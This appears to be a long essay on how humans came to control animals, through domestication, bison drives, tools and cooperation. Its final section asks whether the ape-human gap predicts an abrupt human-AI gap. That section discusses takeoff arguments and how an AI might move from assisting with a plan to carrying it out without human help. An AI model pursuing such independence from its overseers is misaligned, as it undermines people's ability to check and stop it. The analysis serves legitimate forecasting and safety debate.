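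The best-known attempt to breed for tameness began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev took from fur farms. His team bred only from foxes that were friendly to people, for example those that whined and wagged their tails. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, they selected about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. The foxes quickly became tamer. *Being a Dog* adds that they had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than foxes outside the programme, and came to resemble dogs in other ways.

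The foxes were not really wild when the project began, though. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where foxes had fine fur and could breed in captivity. *Being a Dog* reports that farmers had already selected them for docility for more than 50 generations. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* describes criticisms by Kathryn Lord and colleagues, who say that the project started with a few unusually friendly animals and that some of its supposed results, such as changes in appearance, were present from the start.

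The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding signs of domestication in the founding foxes cannot show that such signs don't exist. Her reply is fair, since farmed foxes were arguably already on the way to domestication, but it does not show that selection for tameness produces the other changes. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domestic mammals have only some of the traits that supposedly go together, and *The neural crest cell hypothesis* points out that traits can change together without a single genetic cause.

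The criticisms cast much less doubt on the finding that breeding can reduce an animal's fear of people. They mainly suggest that truly wild foxes would take much longer to change. The result is still striking, because foxes are among the species Clutton-Brock expects to drift away from people as they mature. Breeding can apparently make up for some of a species' lack of sociability.

In most livestock, breeding seems to have changed how strongly animals react more than what they do, as Edward Price, quoted by Grandin and Deesing, concluded about domestication. Domestic sheep still bunch together when frightened, as wild herd animals do, but it takes more to frighten them.

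### Calmer horses with stronger backs

Ancient DNA suggests that early horse breeders changed both behaviour and build. In *Selection at the GSDMC locus in horses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tracked 266 genetic markers in horse remains of different ages to find variants whose spread suggested selection. One was at the ZFPM1 gene, where selection began about 5,000 years ago. In mice, this gene affects anxiety and learning (Nautilus, *What Made Horses Rideable*).

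Within a few centuries, breeders were also strongly favouring a once-rare variant that affects the gene GSDMC. According to CNRS's *Animal domestication*, a statement from the French research organisation involved, changing this gene in mice gave them flatter spines and better coordination. The researchers think the variant made horses easier to ride.

The order makes sense, because a strong back is of little use if people cannot get near the horse. But the evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence about build, because it depends on what one gene does in mice, and nobody can test the temperament of a horse that died 5,000 years ago. Ludovic Orlando, one of the researchers, also stresses in Horse Journals' *Genetic Mutations Made Horses Gentle* that training methods were crucial but left no trace in the DNA.

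### Domestication without a plan

People bred horses for riding, but they probably had no such goal in much earlier domestication. Steklis and colleagues summarise the three pathways to domestication that Zeder describes.

Animals on the commensal pathway came to human settlements to eat waste or to hunt other animals that lived there. The least fearful ones did best, and their descendants became used to people. A partnership developed later, and people began to control breeding only after that. Dogs, cats and chickens followed this pathway.

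The prey pathway to domestication began with hunting. As game became scarce, hunters protected their supply by killing mainly young males and old females, whose deaths hardly reduced the number of births. They later kept captive herds and eventually chose which animals mated. People domesticated sheep, goats and cattle this way. The hunters who started the process were managing their food supply and did not need to foresee that it would lead to tame animals.

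Only the directed pathway began with a plan to domesticate. People who already kept other animals chose a new species, such as the horse, donkey or camel, for a particular purpose like transport. The late date for horses fits this account. *The rise of rideable horses* (Frantz, 2025) puts their domestication at around 4,500 years ago, more than 5,000 years after that of pigs, goats, cattle and sheep.

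Some archaeological evidence supports the idea that domestication began without a plan. Popular Science's *Humans probably didn’t mean to tame sheep and goats* reports on Aşıklı Höyük, a Stone Age town in central Turkey, where archaeologists traced the process through 1,000 years of bones and dung. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a fish that has domesticated small shrimp-like animals, presumably without intending to.

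Cattle may have needed more deliberate effort than this account suggests. Many scholars believe dogs, sheep and goats largely domesticated themselves, but Schwabe (1994), in *Animals in the Ancient World*, argues that cattle could not have, because people had to operate on bulls to control them. Owners castrated bulls, put rings through their noses, and cut off their horns or the sharp tips. Cattle could still have followed the prey pathway, since people could have begun by managing wild herds and turned to surgery once they kept bulls close to home.

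### Ropes, knives and cages

Even gentle herding relies on physical force. WoDaaBe calves spend the night tied to a rope. In the herds Krätli studied, only about 4% of the bulls born over 20 years became regular breeders. The herders castrated or sold the rest, and they quickly removed aggressive animals of either sex. When a child leads the herd with a twig, adults have already removed the animals most likely to attack.

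Many tools also work partly through the animal's mind. Ingold (1994), in *From Trust to Domination*, lists the whip, spur, harness and hobble among the instruments of herding. He disagrees with Karl Marx, who thought that animals have no will and so cannot have a master as a slave does. In Ingold's view, herders use force because animals can resist, and they inflict pain to break that resistance. A hobble restricts a horse's legs whatever the horse feels, but a whip works only on an animal that feels pain and can learn to avoid it. The Fulani herder's stick also serves as a threat from a rival.

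Physical control can achieve a lot with almost no social skill. A mink farmer decides where the animals live, how many breed and when they die, whether or not they accept the farmer. Grandin (2003) observes that farms adopt new handling equipment faster than good handling skills, and that many people still treat beef cattle roughly.

However, frightened animals make physical control more expensive. In the 1990s, very lean pigs became popular with American farmers, but they were more excitable than fatter breeds and often refused to move forward in slaughter plants that processed 1,000 pigs an hour on one line. According to Grandin and Deesing, several large plants had to install a second handling system so that each system could run at 500 pigs an hour. Grandin (2006), in *Safe Handling of Large Animals (Cattle and Horses)*, also lists fear among the reasons livestock injure their handlers.

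Without physical means, social skill gives humans control mainly over where animals range. A trusted herder could lead cattle to pasture and back, but would have little control over their numbers, because persuasion cannot stop a bull from mating or reduce a herd that has grown too large. Nor could the herder make the next generation calmer by choosing its parents. Cages and slaughter, by contrast, can secure every part of dominance.

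This comparison favours physical control partly because modern farmers can afford cages, machinery and delivered feed. A herder in the Sahel who fenced in 50 cattle would have to carry in food and water that the cattle could otherwise walk to.

Getting animals to work takes both technological and social control. A yoke lets an ox pull a plough, but somebody still has to get the ox to walk in a straight line and stop at the end of the field. According to Schwabe, yoked cattle gave farmers their first source of power greater than their own muscles, and produced the grain surpluses that freed some people from growing food.

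## Whether human social skill was aimed at animals or at other humans

A Fulani boy leading cattle uses social skill on the animals, while the Yurok who built a salmon weir used it on one another. To find out which use of social skill human power depends on, one can take a case of human control over animals and ask what would happen without tools, without cooperation among the humans, or without influence over the animals through their own social responses. This test can show whether control needs each of these factors, but not how much credit each deserves, since control may fail when any one of them is missing.

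All three were present at Head-Smashed-In, the cliff in Alberta where foragers killed and processed whole herds of bison.

### How a bison drive worked

*Imagining Head-Smashed-In* (Brink, 2008) dates the first bison drives over the cliff to about 5,800 years ago. An average drive killed about 100 bison, and the total may exceed 100,000. If both figures are right, people held about 1,000 drives, or one every six years on average. The drives were probably not evenly spaced, since Parks Canada's *Head-Smashed-In Buffalo Jump National Historic Site of Canada* describes heavy use for at least 2,000 years.

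A grassy basin of about 40 square kilometres lies behind the cliff. People burned it months in advance so that fresh grass would attract herds, according to the National Trust for Canada's *Cliffside Stories*. Lines of small stone clusters, about five metres apart, run through the basin for kilometres and converge towards the cliff like a funnel. The clusters are no higher than a shoe, and Brink and a crew who dug around several of them found no sign that they had ever been taller. European travellers who saw similar lanes described heaps of brush, sod and dung, so Brink thinks the stones held branches upright. Bison could easily have walked between the markers, but they notice movement despite their weak eyesight and tend to avoid a branch waving in the wind.

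The hardest part was getting a herd into the funnel. Young men called buffalo runners put on the skins of bison calves, approached from downwind and bleated like lost calves. When the cows came to investigate, the runners moved slowly into the funnel and the herd followed. Brink imagines dozens or even hundreds of people keeping the herd there, including women and children in many tribes. Some waved robes when the animals drifted towards the edge, while others closed in behind.

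The hunters let the herd rest often, because bison that run for several kilometres spread out into a line. They started a stampede only in the last kilometre or so, where a downhill slope and a bend hid the cliff. When the leading cows saw the edge and tried to stop, the animals behind pushed them over. Other hunters waited below to kill the survivors.

Very few Europeans saw people drive bison to a cliff, so Brink relies mostly on accounts of pounds, wooden corrals into which people drove bison in the same way. The description of the round-up therefore has better support than the description of the final moments at the cliff.

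### Removing one factor at a time

The hunters could not have made the lanes without tools. A funnel with two sides, each five kilometres long, and a marker every five metres needs 2,000 markers. Plains people usually lived in groups of 50 to 70, and even a gathering of several hundred would have been too few to take the markers' place. Weapons probably mattered less in the early drives, when the drop was nearly 20 metres and killed most of the animals. Bones, soil and fallen rock have since halved the drop by raising the ground below, so later hunters had more survivors to kill.

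Without cooperation, people could still have killed bison, but far fewer at a time. The painter George Catlin described lone hunters who crawled up to a herd under a wolf skin and shot the fattest animal. No lone hunter could lure a herd from the front while guarding both sides and blocking its retreat. Cooperation required discipline, because one impatient person could frighten the herd away. During an Omaha hunt, one man directed the whole tribe, and people kept strict silence and muzzled or killed barking dogs. Plains tribes generally had "warrior" or "police" societies, according to *Military societies*, a study of self-governance among Native Americans.

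To imagine the hunt without influence over the herd, we have to separate the tricks that rely on the bison's social behavior from those that don't. A waving branch or a hidden cliff might fool an animal that lived alone. But imitating a calf's cry works only because cows protect calves, and the crush at the cliff's edge happens only because bison run together behind leaders.

Hunters could have managed without the cry, since they also moved herds with small fires or by posing as wolves. A Piikani elder, Billy Strikes With A Gun, told Brink that in winter hunters laid a line of frozen dung to the cliff so that it looked like a trail other bison had used safely. But they had no substitute for the herd's habit of running together. Brink reports the theory that 200 bison would all escape if they arrived in a line and all die if they arrived in a pack, but admits that little data supports it.

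The drive therefore needed all three factors. The hunters' influence over the herd was also fragile and lasted a few days at most. Herds sometimes charged through the lanes and trampled people. At a Cree pound in the 1850s, an old bull noticed an uncovered gap in the wall, and about 200 bison escaped through it.

### Hunting bison in other ways

These answers are judgements about what would have happened, but changes in hunters' methods over time provide a partial check on them. *American bison kill site use and abandonment amid drought and cultural shifts* (2026) examines Bergstrom, a small site in Montana where people hunted bison on and off for about 700 years, until around 1,100 years ago. Pollen and the spores of dung fungi show that the vegetation stayed much the same and large grazers remained. The study concludes that people left because drought had left less water for processing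 carcasses and because they were turning to larger drives elsewhere.

Across the region, bison remains at archaeological sites became 5.5 times as frequent over the last 11,700 years, while remains in natural deposits did not increase. So people were apparently killing more bison even though bison had not become more common. Larger hunting parties may have made this possible, but a growing human population could have had the same effect. The comparison uses only 76 dated natural deposits, against 579 archaeological ones.

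Horses reached the northern Plains in the early 1700s, and hunting with horses and guns soon replaced the old drives. By about 1880, commercial and Native hunters had killed almost all the bison. Hide hunters still exploited the herd's social behavior by shooting the leaders first to confuse the rest, but they no longer had to lure the animals anywhere. *The association between continual, year-round hunting and bellowing rate of bison bulls* describes modern hunts on fenced pastures in which two people with rifles approach the herd and kill up to eight bison in six hours. The few people present at these hunts rely on rifles and fences made by many others.

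Bison survived thousands of years of being hunted in drives, then nearly disappeared within two centuries of the arrival of horses and guns. Better weapons and a large market for hides both contributed to the collapse. Skill at luring herds had not by itself given people control over the size of the bison population.

### Solitary animals and cattle

*Archaic humans in the Middle Palaeolithic Levant conducted planned and selective intercepts* cites evidence that Neanderthals repeatedly hunted adult male straight-tusked elephants, each as big as several wild cattle. Many bull elephants today spend much of their time alone, and if these did too, the hunters had no herd whose habits they could exploit. They would have needed weapons and probably one another's help. But the evidence for large groups is indirect. One elephant may have provided enough meat to bring several groups together, or one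 group may have stored the meat.

The Inuit hunter at a seal's breathing hole is a clearer case. He could kill the seal alone, without using its social responses, but he needed a harpoon and had to learn from other people how to make and use it. His hunt still depended on cooperation if cooperation includes teaching.

Cattle are different because people want them alive. If cattle did not accept people as leaders or rivals, farmers would need more fences and more delivered feed. A herder without tools could still lead the cattle but could not control their breeding. Herders also depend on other people to teach them, guard the herd and buy the animals.

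Handlers can also make an animal easier to control physically without relying on its social behavior. At Elk Island National Park in Alberta, staff hold bison in narrow chutes to vaccinate them. Bison that could see out through the slats panicked and sometimes tore the chutes apart, so the staff fitted solid walls, which kept them much calmer. Plains hunters had likewise hung hides around flimsy pounds to keep bison from seeing out.

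### Who decides what happens to chimpanzees

*Apes Overview* estimates that there are 114,200 to 317,000 central chimpanzees, 170,000 to 250,000 eastern ones and 17,600 to 96,700 western ones, and a fourth subspecies is much rarer. These ranges add up to roughly 300,000 to 660,000, so there are at least 12,000 people for every chimpanzee. Counts of single populations can be more precise. Uganda's first dedicated chimpanzee census in Bwindi Impenetrable National Park estimated 426 from their nests in 2025 (ATTA's *Bwindi census confirms 426 chimpanzees* (2026)).

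Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016), in *Pan troglodytes*, attribute the decline of chimpanzees to poaching, infectious disease and habitat loss from expanding human activity. According to Mongabay's *western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017), western chimpanzees declined by more than 80% in about 25 years, and contact with people and their waste exposes them to disease. Gabon lost half its great apes to poaching and disease between 1983 and 2000, a fall of about 4% a year (IUCN Red List's *Pan troglodytes ssp troglodytes* (2016)).

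None of these threats depends on skill at influencing chimpanzees. A logger does not need them to accept him as a leader, and a virus spreads whether or not anyone intends it to. Guides and researchers get some groups used to visitors, but most of the human effect on the species would continue without that. People could kill few chimpanzees and clear little forest without guns, snares and saws. A lone hunter with a gun could still kill some without anyone's cooperation, but timber companies, meat markets and national parks all require people to cooperate.

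Conservation depends on influencing people. Killing, capturing or trading in live chimpanzees is illegal in every country where they live, but these laws work only if people obey them. Said (2026) reports in *TANAPA steps up protection of Gombe chimpanzees* that Tanzania's park authority is strengthening law enforcement and involving local communities. At Campo Ma'an in Cameroon, camera traps help conservationists decide where to send anti-poaching patrols (African Wildlife Foundation, *The Forest's Quiet Witnesses*).

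Even so, Berggorilla's *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* found that every great ape subspecies except the mountain gorilla was declining. Governments have decided that chimpanzees should survive but have not made enough people act accordingly, and chimpanzees have no say in the decision or in whether people follow it.

### Comparing the cases

The table gives the likely result of removing each factor.

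| Case | No tools | No cooperation among humans | No influence through the animals' social responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bison drive | Drive fails | Lone hunters kill a few bison | Drive fails, but other hunting continues |
| Solitary large animals | Hunt fails | Hunt probably fails, or nobody learns how to do it | No change |
| Managed cattle | Herding continues, but control of breeding is lost | Herding shrinks to what one untaught person can manage | Control continues at greater expense |
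| Wild chimpanzees | Most hunting and forest clearance stops | Some local killing continues | Almost no change |

In every case, humans would lose most of their control over the animals if they didn't cooperate with each other, and much of it if they had no tools. Social influence over the animals matters less consistently. It makes the most lasting difference with cattle, which people must move, feed and handle every day for years.

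The bison drive is an exception, because the hunters needed to influence animals they were about to kill. They were on foot and their weapons killed only at short range, so it helped to get the herd to move to a place where they could kill it. Once hunters had horses and rifles, they could kill more bison with much less luring. Influence over prey therefore seems to have mattered most when weapons were weak.

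### The objection from livestock

Livestock may seem to overturn this conclusion, because they outweigh all wild mammals by about ten to one. If social influence matters mainly for animals that people keep alive, it matters for most of the mammals, by weight, that humans control.

This objection is partly right. Farmers might never have kept cattle or sheep if those animals had been as hard to lead as zebras. Control over one species can also give people power over another. Riders who hunted bison on horseback controlled their horses partly through the horses' social responses.

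But the growth of livestock is harder to explain this way. The total weight of domesticated animals has risen fivefold since 1850, and nothing suggests that farmers' skill at leading them improved that much. Machinery, fences and bought feed, which all require cooperation among people, are more plausible causes. And if humans caused the extinctions in Australia and the Americas, they had great power over large animals before they kept any livestock. Social influence over animals helps explain why people could farm certain species, but it explains much less about how humans came to dominate the rest.

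### Animals that cannot bargain

The test is also weak evidence about power over beings that can talk. A herder can give a cow salt today but cannot promise it salt next month in return for good behaviour. Runners could keep using the calf's cry for generations because no bison that escaped could explain the trick to another herd.

Plains hunters worried that the bison they hunted would alert others. The fur trader Alexander Henry wrote in the early 1800s that they let no bison escape from a drive, "to prevent alarming other herds". Another traveller found bison skulls with sage stuffed into the eye sockets and nostrils, and his guides said this kept the skulls from warning living bison.

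If bison could have warned one another in words, the hunters' trick might soon have stopped working. But the hunters could also have made deals with some bison against others, or threatened them with future harm. Language makes it easier both to resist domination and to gain power by persuasion, and the animal cases cannot show which effect would be larger. They are therefore a poor guide to how much power an AI could gain by persuading people.

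## Whether technology and cooperation can be separated as causes

Asking what would happen to a hunt without tools, or without cooperation, assumes that the two are separate, and a sceptic could object that they are not. People learn toolmaking from other people, so technology is partly a product of cooperation. Weapons also change how people can treat one another, so cooperation may partly be a product of technology. If each depends on the other, it may make no sense to ask which one gave humans power over other species.

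### Teaching people to make stone flakes

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested how much learning from another person helps people acquire the oldest known toolmaking technique. In the experiment, 184 students used a granite hammerstone to strike sharp flakes from lumps of flint. Each student learned for five minutes, made as many good flakes as possible from one lump, and then taught the next student. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain of up to ten people.

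The researchers varied how learners could learn from a tutor. Some learners saw only the tutor's finished flakes, while others watched the tutor at work. In a third condition, the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip. The fourth condition added gestures, and the fifth added speech. The table gives the estimated results for the first learner in a chain.

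| How the learner was able to learn | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 16 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 18 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 20 | 72% | 6% |
| Teaching with gestures | 22 | 72% | 7% |
| Teaching with speech | 25 | 73% | 10% |

Watching a tutor was hardly better than studying the finished flakes, while spoken teaching roughly tripled the chance that a blow would succeed. But the benefit faded quickly, and by the fifth person in a chain, students in all five conditions performed about equally well. Tutors kept passing on correct advice about the edge of the striking surface, but soon stopped passing on the advice about the angle.

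Morgan and colleagues suggest that the earliest toolmakers mostly watched one another, and that this made improvements hard to pass on and helped keep their tools unchanged for so long. They also suggest that relying on stone tools favoured the evolution of teaching and eventually language. They acknowledge that five minutes is unrealistically short for a skill that takes years to master, and that the five groups might have converged with more practice.

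*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* gave people much more time and no tutor. Each of 28 people spent up to four hours alone with a river cobble, a block of granite, a glass hemisphere and a box they could open by cutting a rope. The 25 who had never seen anyone make a stone tool all discovered at least one toolmaking technique, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it without help. On average, participants first broke off a sharp piece after about 36 minutes.

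Some researchers argue that stone-working is so dangerous that early learners must have had instruction. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) replies that the danger does not prove this. It cites meerkats, which bring their young scorpions with the stingers removed. This makes learning safer, but the young still work out for themselves how to catch a scorpion.

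Other experiments cast doubt on the link between toolmaking and speech in particular. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, found that 30 beginners learned better from gestures or speech than from imitation. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people given only spoken instructions did worse than people shown only gestures. They conclude that speech may have evolved for reasons unrelated to toolmaking.

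Not all technology has to come from other people, since a person can work out how to make the simplest stone flakes alone. Kayaks and bows much more plausibly depend on others, because they took generations of improvement.

### Growing up among skilled people

In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2023) thinks experiments like the one with the students leave out much of how people learn. A chain experiment treats the tutor as the only source of information, but a person learning to work stone also learns by handling the stone.

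Sterelny distinguishes recipes from skills. A recipe is a fixed series of steps, such as adding ash to maize. A skill lets someone handle new situations. An animal tracker, for example, has to read prints that overlap, fade and break off, so memorising the perfect prints in a field guide is not enough.

In the forager societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn many skills with little formal instruction. From about age three to twelve, they spend most of the day in mixed-age play groups. They borrow any blade that nobody is using, watch adults working in the open and get advice from slightly older children. In one Australian game, a child makes an animal track and the others guess what it is. A finished stone tool also helps, because its marks preserve some evidence of how its maker shaped it.

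On this account, technology and cooperation support each other. Skilled adults with good tools can find enough food without putting their children to work, and the children use the free time to become skilled themselves. Sterelny's *The Evolved Apprentice Model* responds to a critic who doubts that hunting was economically critical to foragers. Sterelny is not persuaded, but sees some merit in the view that men hunted partly to show off. If they did, better hunting tools may have done less to support children than the account suggests.

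Sterelny's evidence comes from recent foragers. He infers that people 100,000 years ago learned in a similar way, partly because it is hard to imagine how else they could have learned such demanding skills. Researchers also disagree about how much recent foragers teach. Boyette and Hewlett review one group of studies that found little or no teaching. If those studies are right, adults may have helped children learn mainly by letting them watch and letting them play with dangerous things.

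### Weapons against bullies

Tools may also have influenced cooperation. In most primates that live in groups with several adults of each sex, the top male gets his position by beating the others in single combat, according to *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) argues that in egalitarian human groups, the rest of the group unites against anyone who tries to dominate it. A review in American Scientist lists ridicule, ostracism and execution among the methods he describes.

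Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) later gave weapons a central role in *Zoon politikon*. They argue that deadly weapons, together with people's dependence on one another, made it impossible to rule by strength alone. Leaders had to persuade others to follow them, so natural selection favoured people who were good at speaking and at politics.

*Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* explains how a weapon could help even someone with no allies. A weak male with a sharp stick can badly wound the strongest male in the group, especially in a surprise attack. Unlike horns or claws, a stick does not have to evolve, and its use can spread through the whole group by copying.

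The biologist Paul Bingham puts more weight on the ability of groups to attack from a distance. His theory, set out in *Human uniqueness* (1999), is that thrown weapons made it easy to punish people who cheat or refuse to do their share. *Throwing stones to kill from distance* (2018) summarises the theory as saying that this allowed humans to cooperate so widely with non-relatives.

Fighting from a distance could make punishment much safer because it lets a group attack all at once. Suppose ten people want to subdue a strong man. They need to land ten blows, and he injures one of them in every round that he stays on his feet. If only one attacker at a time can get close enough to hit him, the fight lasts ten rounds and each attacker suffers one injury on average. If all ten can throw stones at once, the fight lasts one round and each attacker suffers a tenth of an injury on average.

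This would help solve the problem of the man who hangs back in battle, whom nobody wants to confront alone. *Human uniqueness self interest and social cooperation* (2008) uses a mathematical model to support the theory and concludes that a new ability to threaten others may have been the "essential initiating event" in the evolution of human cooperation.

### Doubts about the role of weapons

Anatomy gives the theory some support. Other apes throw underarm and with poor aim. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reports that the hominin shoulder began to look like ours with *Homo erectus*, nearly two million years ago. But we can't tell from the shoulder what hominins threw things at. Key suggests that they may have thrown sticks and stones to drive scavengers off a carcass or to separate young animals from a herd, though he calls some of these steps conjecture.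 He dates the first known wooden spears to about 400,000 years ago, and the Schöningen spears now seem to be only half that old.

Apes can also restrain a strong individual without using weapons. Boehm himself describes how most of the other males at Gombe, in Tanzania, united to drive away a former alpha male chimpanzee named Goblin when he tried to return. At Mahale, also in Tanzania, several females and males helped the alpha male chase off an exiled former alpha. *Whither dominance?* (2024) describes male and female bonobos as "co-dominant", although the males are larger.

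These cases show that such alliances can form without weapons, but they don't show that weapons make no difference. Observers saw an alliance like the one against Goblin only once in 35 years at Gombe. In many human societies these alliances became permanent, and weapons are one of several possible causes. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (2008) favours larger brains as the explanation, because they would help people keep track of conflicts and recruit allies. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) emphasises gossip, which lets people find out whom they can trust before they confront a bully. In its model, gossip works only up to a certain group size, which may be about 150 for modern humans.

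Later history also counts against any simple link between weapons and equality. According to Gintis and colleagues, powerful rulers returned within the last 12,000 years or so, once people could accumulate wealth. Weapons were improving during that time, but a rich man could presumably pay other men to carry them. Weapons may well have changed how people cooperated, but people can use the same kind of weapon to resist a bully or to keep one in power.

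### Why joint causes have no fixed shares

The sceptic's objection combines two different problems. One is that two developments can each lead to the other in turn. Key describes a hand bone from a *Homo erectus* that lived 1.42 million years ago, with a small projection that steadies the hand under heavy loads. Hominins began making large handaxes more than 300,000 years earlier. The projection may have evolved because people used heavy tools, or it may have come first and made those tools practical. He calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. More fossils could in principle show which came first, and better dates could do the same for weapons and alliances.

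Better dates cannot solve the other problem, which arises when two causes act together. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained it in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Each man's work is useful only with the other's, so we cannot assign either man a fixed share of the wall.

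The same difficulty arises if human power is technology multiplied by coordination. Suppose each starts at 1 and rises to 10, so power rises from 1 to 100. If technology improves first, power goes from 1 to 10, a gain of 9. Coordination then takes it from 10 to 100, a gain of 90, and so seems to have contributed ten times as much. But if coordination improves first, it adds 9 and technology adds 90. Each factor improves by the same amount in either order, and the second adds more only because it multiplies a larger number.

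The removal test has a similar limitation. Returning either factor to 1 cuts power from 100 to 10, a loss of 90%. The two losses add up to 180%, so they cannot be each factor's share of the total.

Each factor multiplied power by ten, so comparing ratios gives them equal credit in either order. But this depends on power being an exact product, and it measures the ratio by which power grew rather than the amount. Lewontin makes an exception for causes that simply add up, as with the two bricklayers. If power were technology plus coordination, each would contribute 9 whichever came first.

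Comparing different societies does not solve the problem either, because the apparent importance of each cause depends on which societies are compared. Lewontin made this point about genes and environments. Suppose power is technology multiplied by coordination, and four groups have technology scores of 1 or 10 and coordination scores of 5 or 6. Their power is 5, 6, 50 and 60, so technology seems to explain almost all the variation. If the technology and coordination scores are swapped, the power values stay the same, but coordination now seems to explain almost all the variation. *Diversity and its causes* (2022) asks which mixture of genes and environments should count as the standard one, and human history has no obvious standard mixture of technology and coordination.

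Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that some of Lewontin's own examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. The complaint applies even more to a "technology score" of 10, which nobody can measure. Researchers can measure how far a spear flies or how many people built a fish trap, and these may combine in different ways. A salmon weir is useless until enough people have worked on it, whereas a single hunter can kill a seal with a harpoon. Multiplication is therefore only an illustration, but the problem of dividing the credit remains whenever one factor changes the effect of the other.

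### Where know-how comes from and who has to use it

Technology and cooperation therefore have no fixed shares in human power, but we can still tell them apart. For any technology, we can ask where the know-how came from, whose help its user needs, and whether someone with the tool or the instructions could act alone.

A rifle exists only because many people cooperated. Generations of people improved its design, and miners, chemists and machinists supplied the parts. But its owner can shoot a leopard alone, and none of those people can withdraw their work at the moment of firing, because it is already finished. The shot itself is therefore an example of the technological route to power.

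How long a rifle's owner can act alone depends on how many cartridges he has. Once they run out, he needs other people again unless he can make ammunition himself. The table compares the rifle with other ways of gaining power.

| Means | Could one person work it out? | Who must take part in using it? | What does the user need from others later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp stone flake | Yes | One person | Nothing |
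| Stones thrown at a bully | Probably | Several people | Their continued support |
| Seal harpoon | Very unlikely | One person | Little, if the hunter can repair it |
| Rifle | No | One person | Ammunition and spare parts |
| Salmon weir | Unlikely | About 70 builders | Their labour again next year |

The thrown stones and the rifle require cooperation at different stages. Anyone can pick up a stone, but it takes several people to use stones safely against a much stronger man. One person can use the rifle, but it took a whole society to produce it.

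A written manual also separates the origin of know-how from its use. If Burke and Wills had carried a page explaining how to wash nardoo flour and what to eat with it, they could have used what the Yandruwandha knew without any Yandruwandha present. They would have needed only the page, the plants and enough strength to do the work, though the knowledge would still have come from many generations of Aboriginal people.

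A manual is more useful for a recipe than for a skill. As Sterelny points out, a field guide cannot prepare a tracker for every broken trail. A reader without a teacher has to fill the gaps by practising, which takes time and materials. The people who taught themselves to make stone flakes show that this is sometimes possible, but they were learning one of the simplest techniques known.

If someone needs other people's help to use a tool or weapon, those people can also stop them by refusing to help. The Yurok weir builders could have refused to work, and if enough had, there would have been no weir. An alliance of stone throwers likewise falls apart if too many members change sides. A man with a loaded rifle can fire it without anyone's agreement until he needs more cartridges.

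## Whether the gap between apes and humans predicts a similar gap between humans and AI

The history of human power might help predict how AI will develop, even if that power can't be divided into fixed shares due to technology and cooperation. One lineage of apes became vastly more capable than the rest within a few million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. Some people infer that AI systems could pull as far ahead of humans as humans did of other apes, or do so just as abruptly. An argument that the gap could be large may not show that it could open quickly, or vice versa.

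### From larger brains to larger computers

The human brain seems to differ little from a chimpanzee's. It is three or four times the size and similar in design, yet only humans do science. Developers can quadruple the computing power behind an AI model fairly quickly. If ability depends on computing power in AI as it seems to depend on brain size in apes, one ordinary upgrade might produce a gap as wide as the one between apes and humans.

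*Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago, in the last 0.05% of the history of life. AI research is about 70 years old, so a change on the same relative timescale would take about 13 days. The comparison shows how sudden the human change was relative to what came before, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody has shown that AI research follows evolution's timetable.

The archaeological record weakens the argument from brain size. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours without gaining comparable power, and *Homo sapiens* existed for well over 100,000 years before the Australian extinctions. A bigger brain may have been necessary, but something else had to happen too, and the prediction for AI depends on what that was.

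### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an explanation of the jump from apes to humans that gives little reason to expect a similar jump from humans to AI. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes the explanation at length and then criticises it.

Christiano points out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, design tools or build up culture, because these abilities made little difference to how a chimpanzee lived. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things but were not selected for. Once our ancestors' circumstances made the abilities useful, evolution could improve them quickly.

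Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals and has no foresight. A group whose members teach one another well may eventually dominate other species, but the individual teacher gains very little from passing knowledge on, so selection for teaching could stay weak.

AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems more useful at every stage. They should find simple, valuable improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. Christiano's general rule is that selection gradually changes the traits it selects for, but may change other traits abruptly.

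That rule limits how reassuring the argument can be. Developers select for usefulness, not for the ability to take control from people, so that ability could still change abruptly. Ngo mentions that an AI system can be valuable before it can do a whole job, because people can fill the gaps in its abilities. For example, a system that can carry out 95 of the 100 steps in a plan is already very useful to someone who can do the other five. Learning those five steps would make it only slightly more useful to that person, but would let it carry out the plan without help.

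### Improvements that developers might overlook

Christiano's argument depends on two claims, and Ngo doubts both. Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. He says both figures are very hard to pin down.

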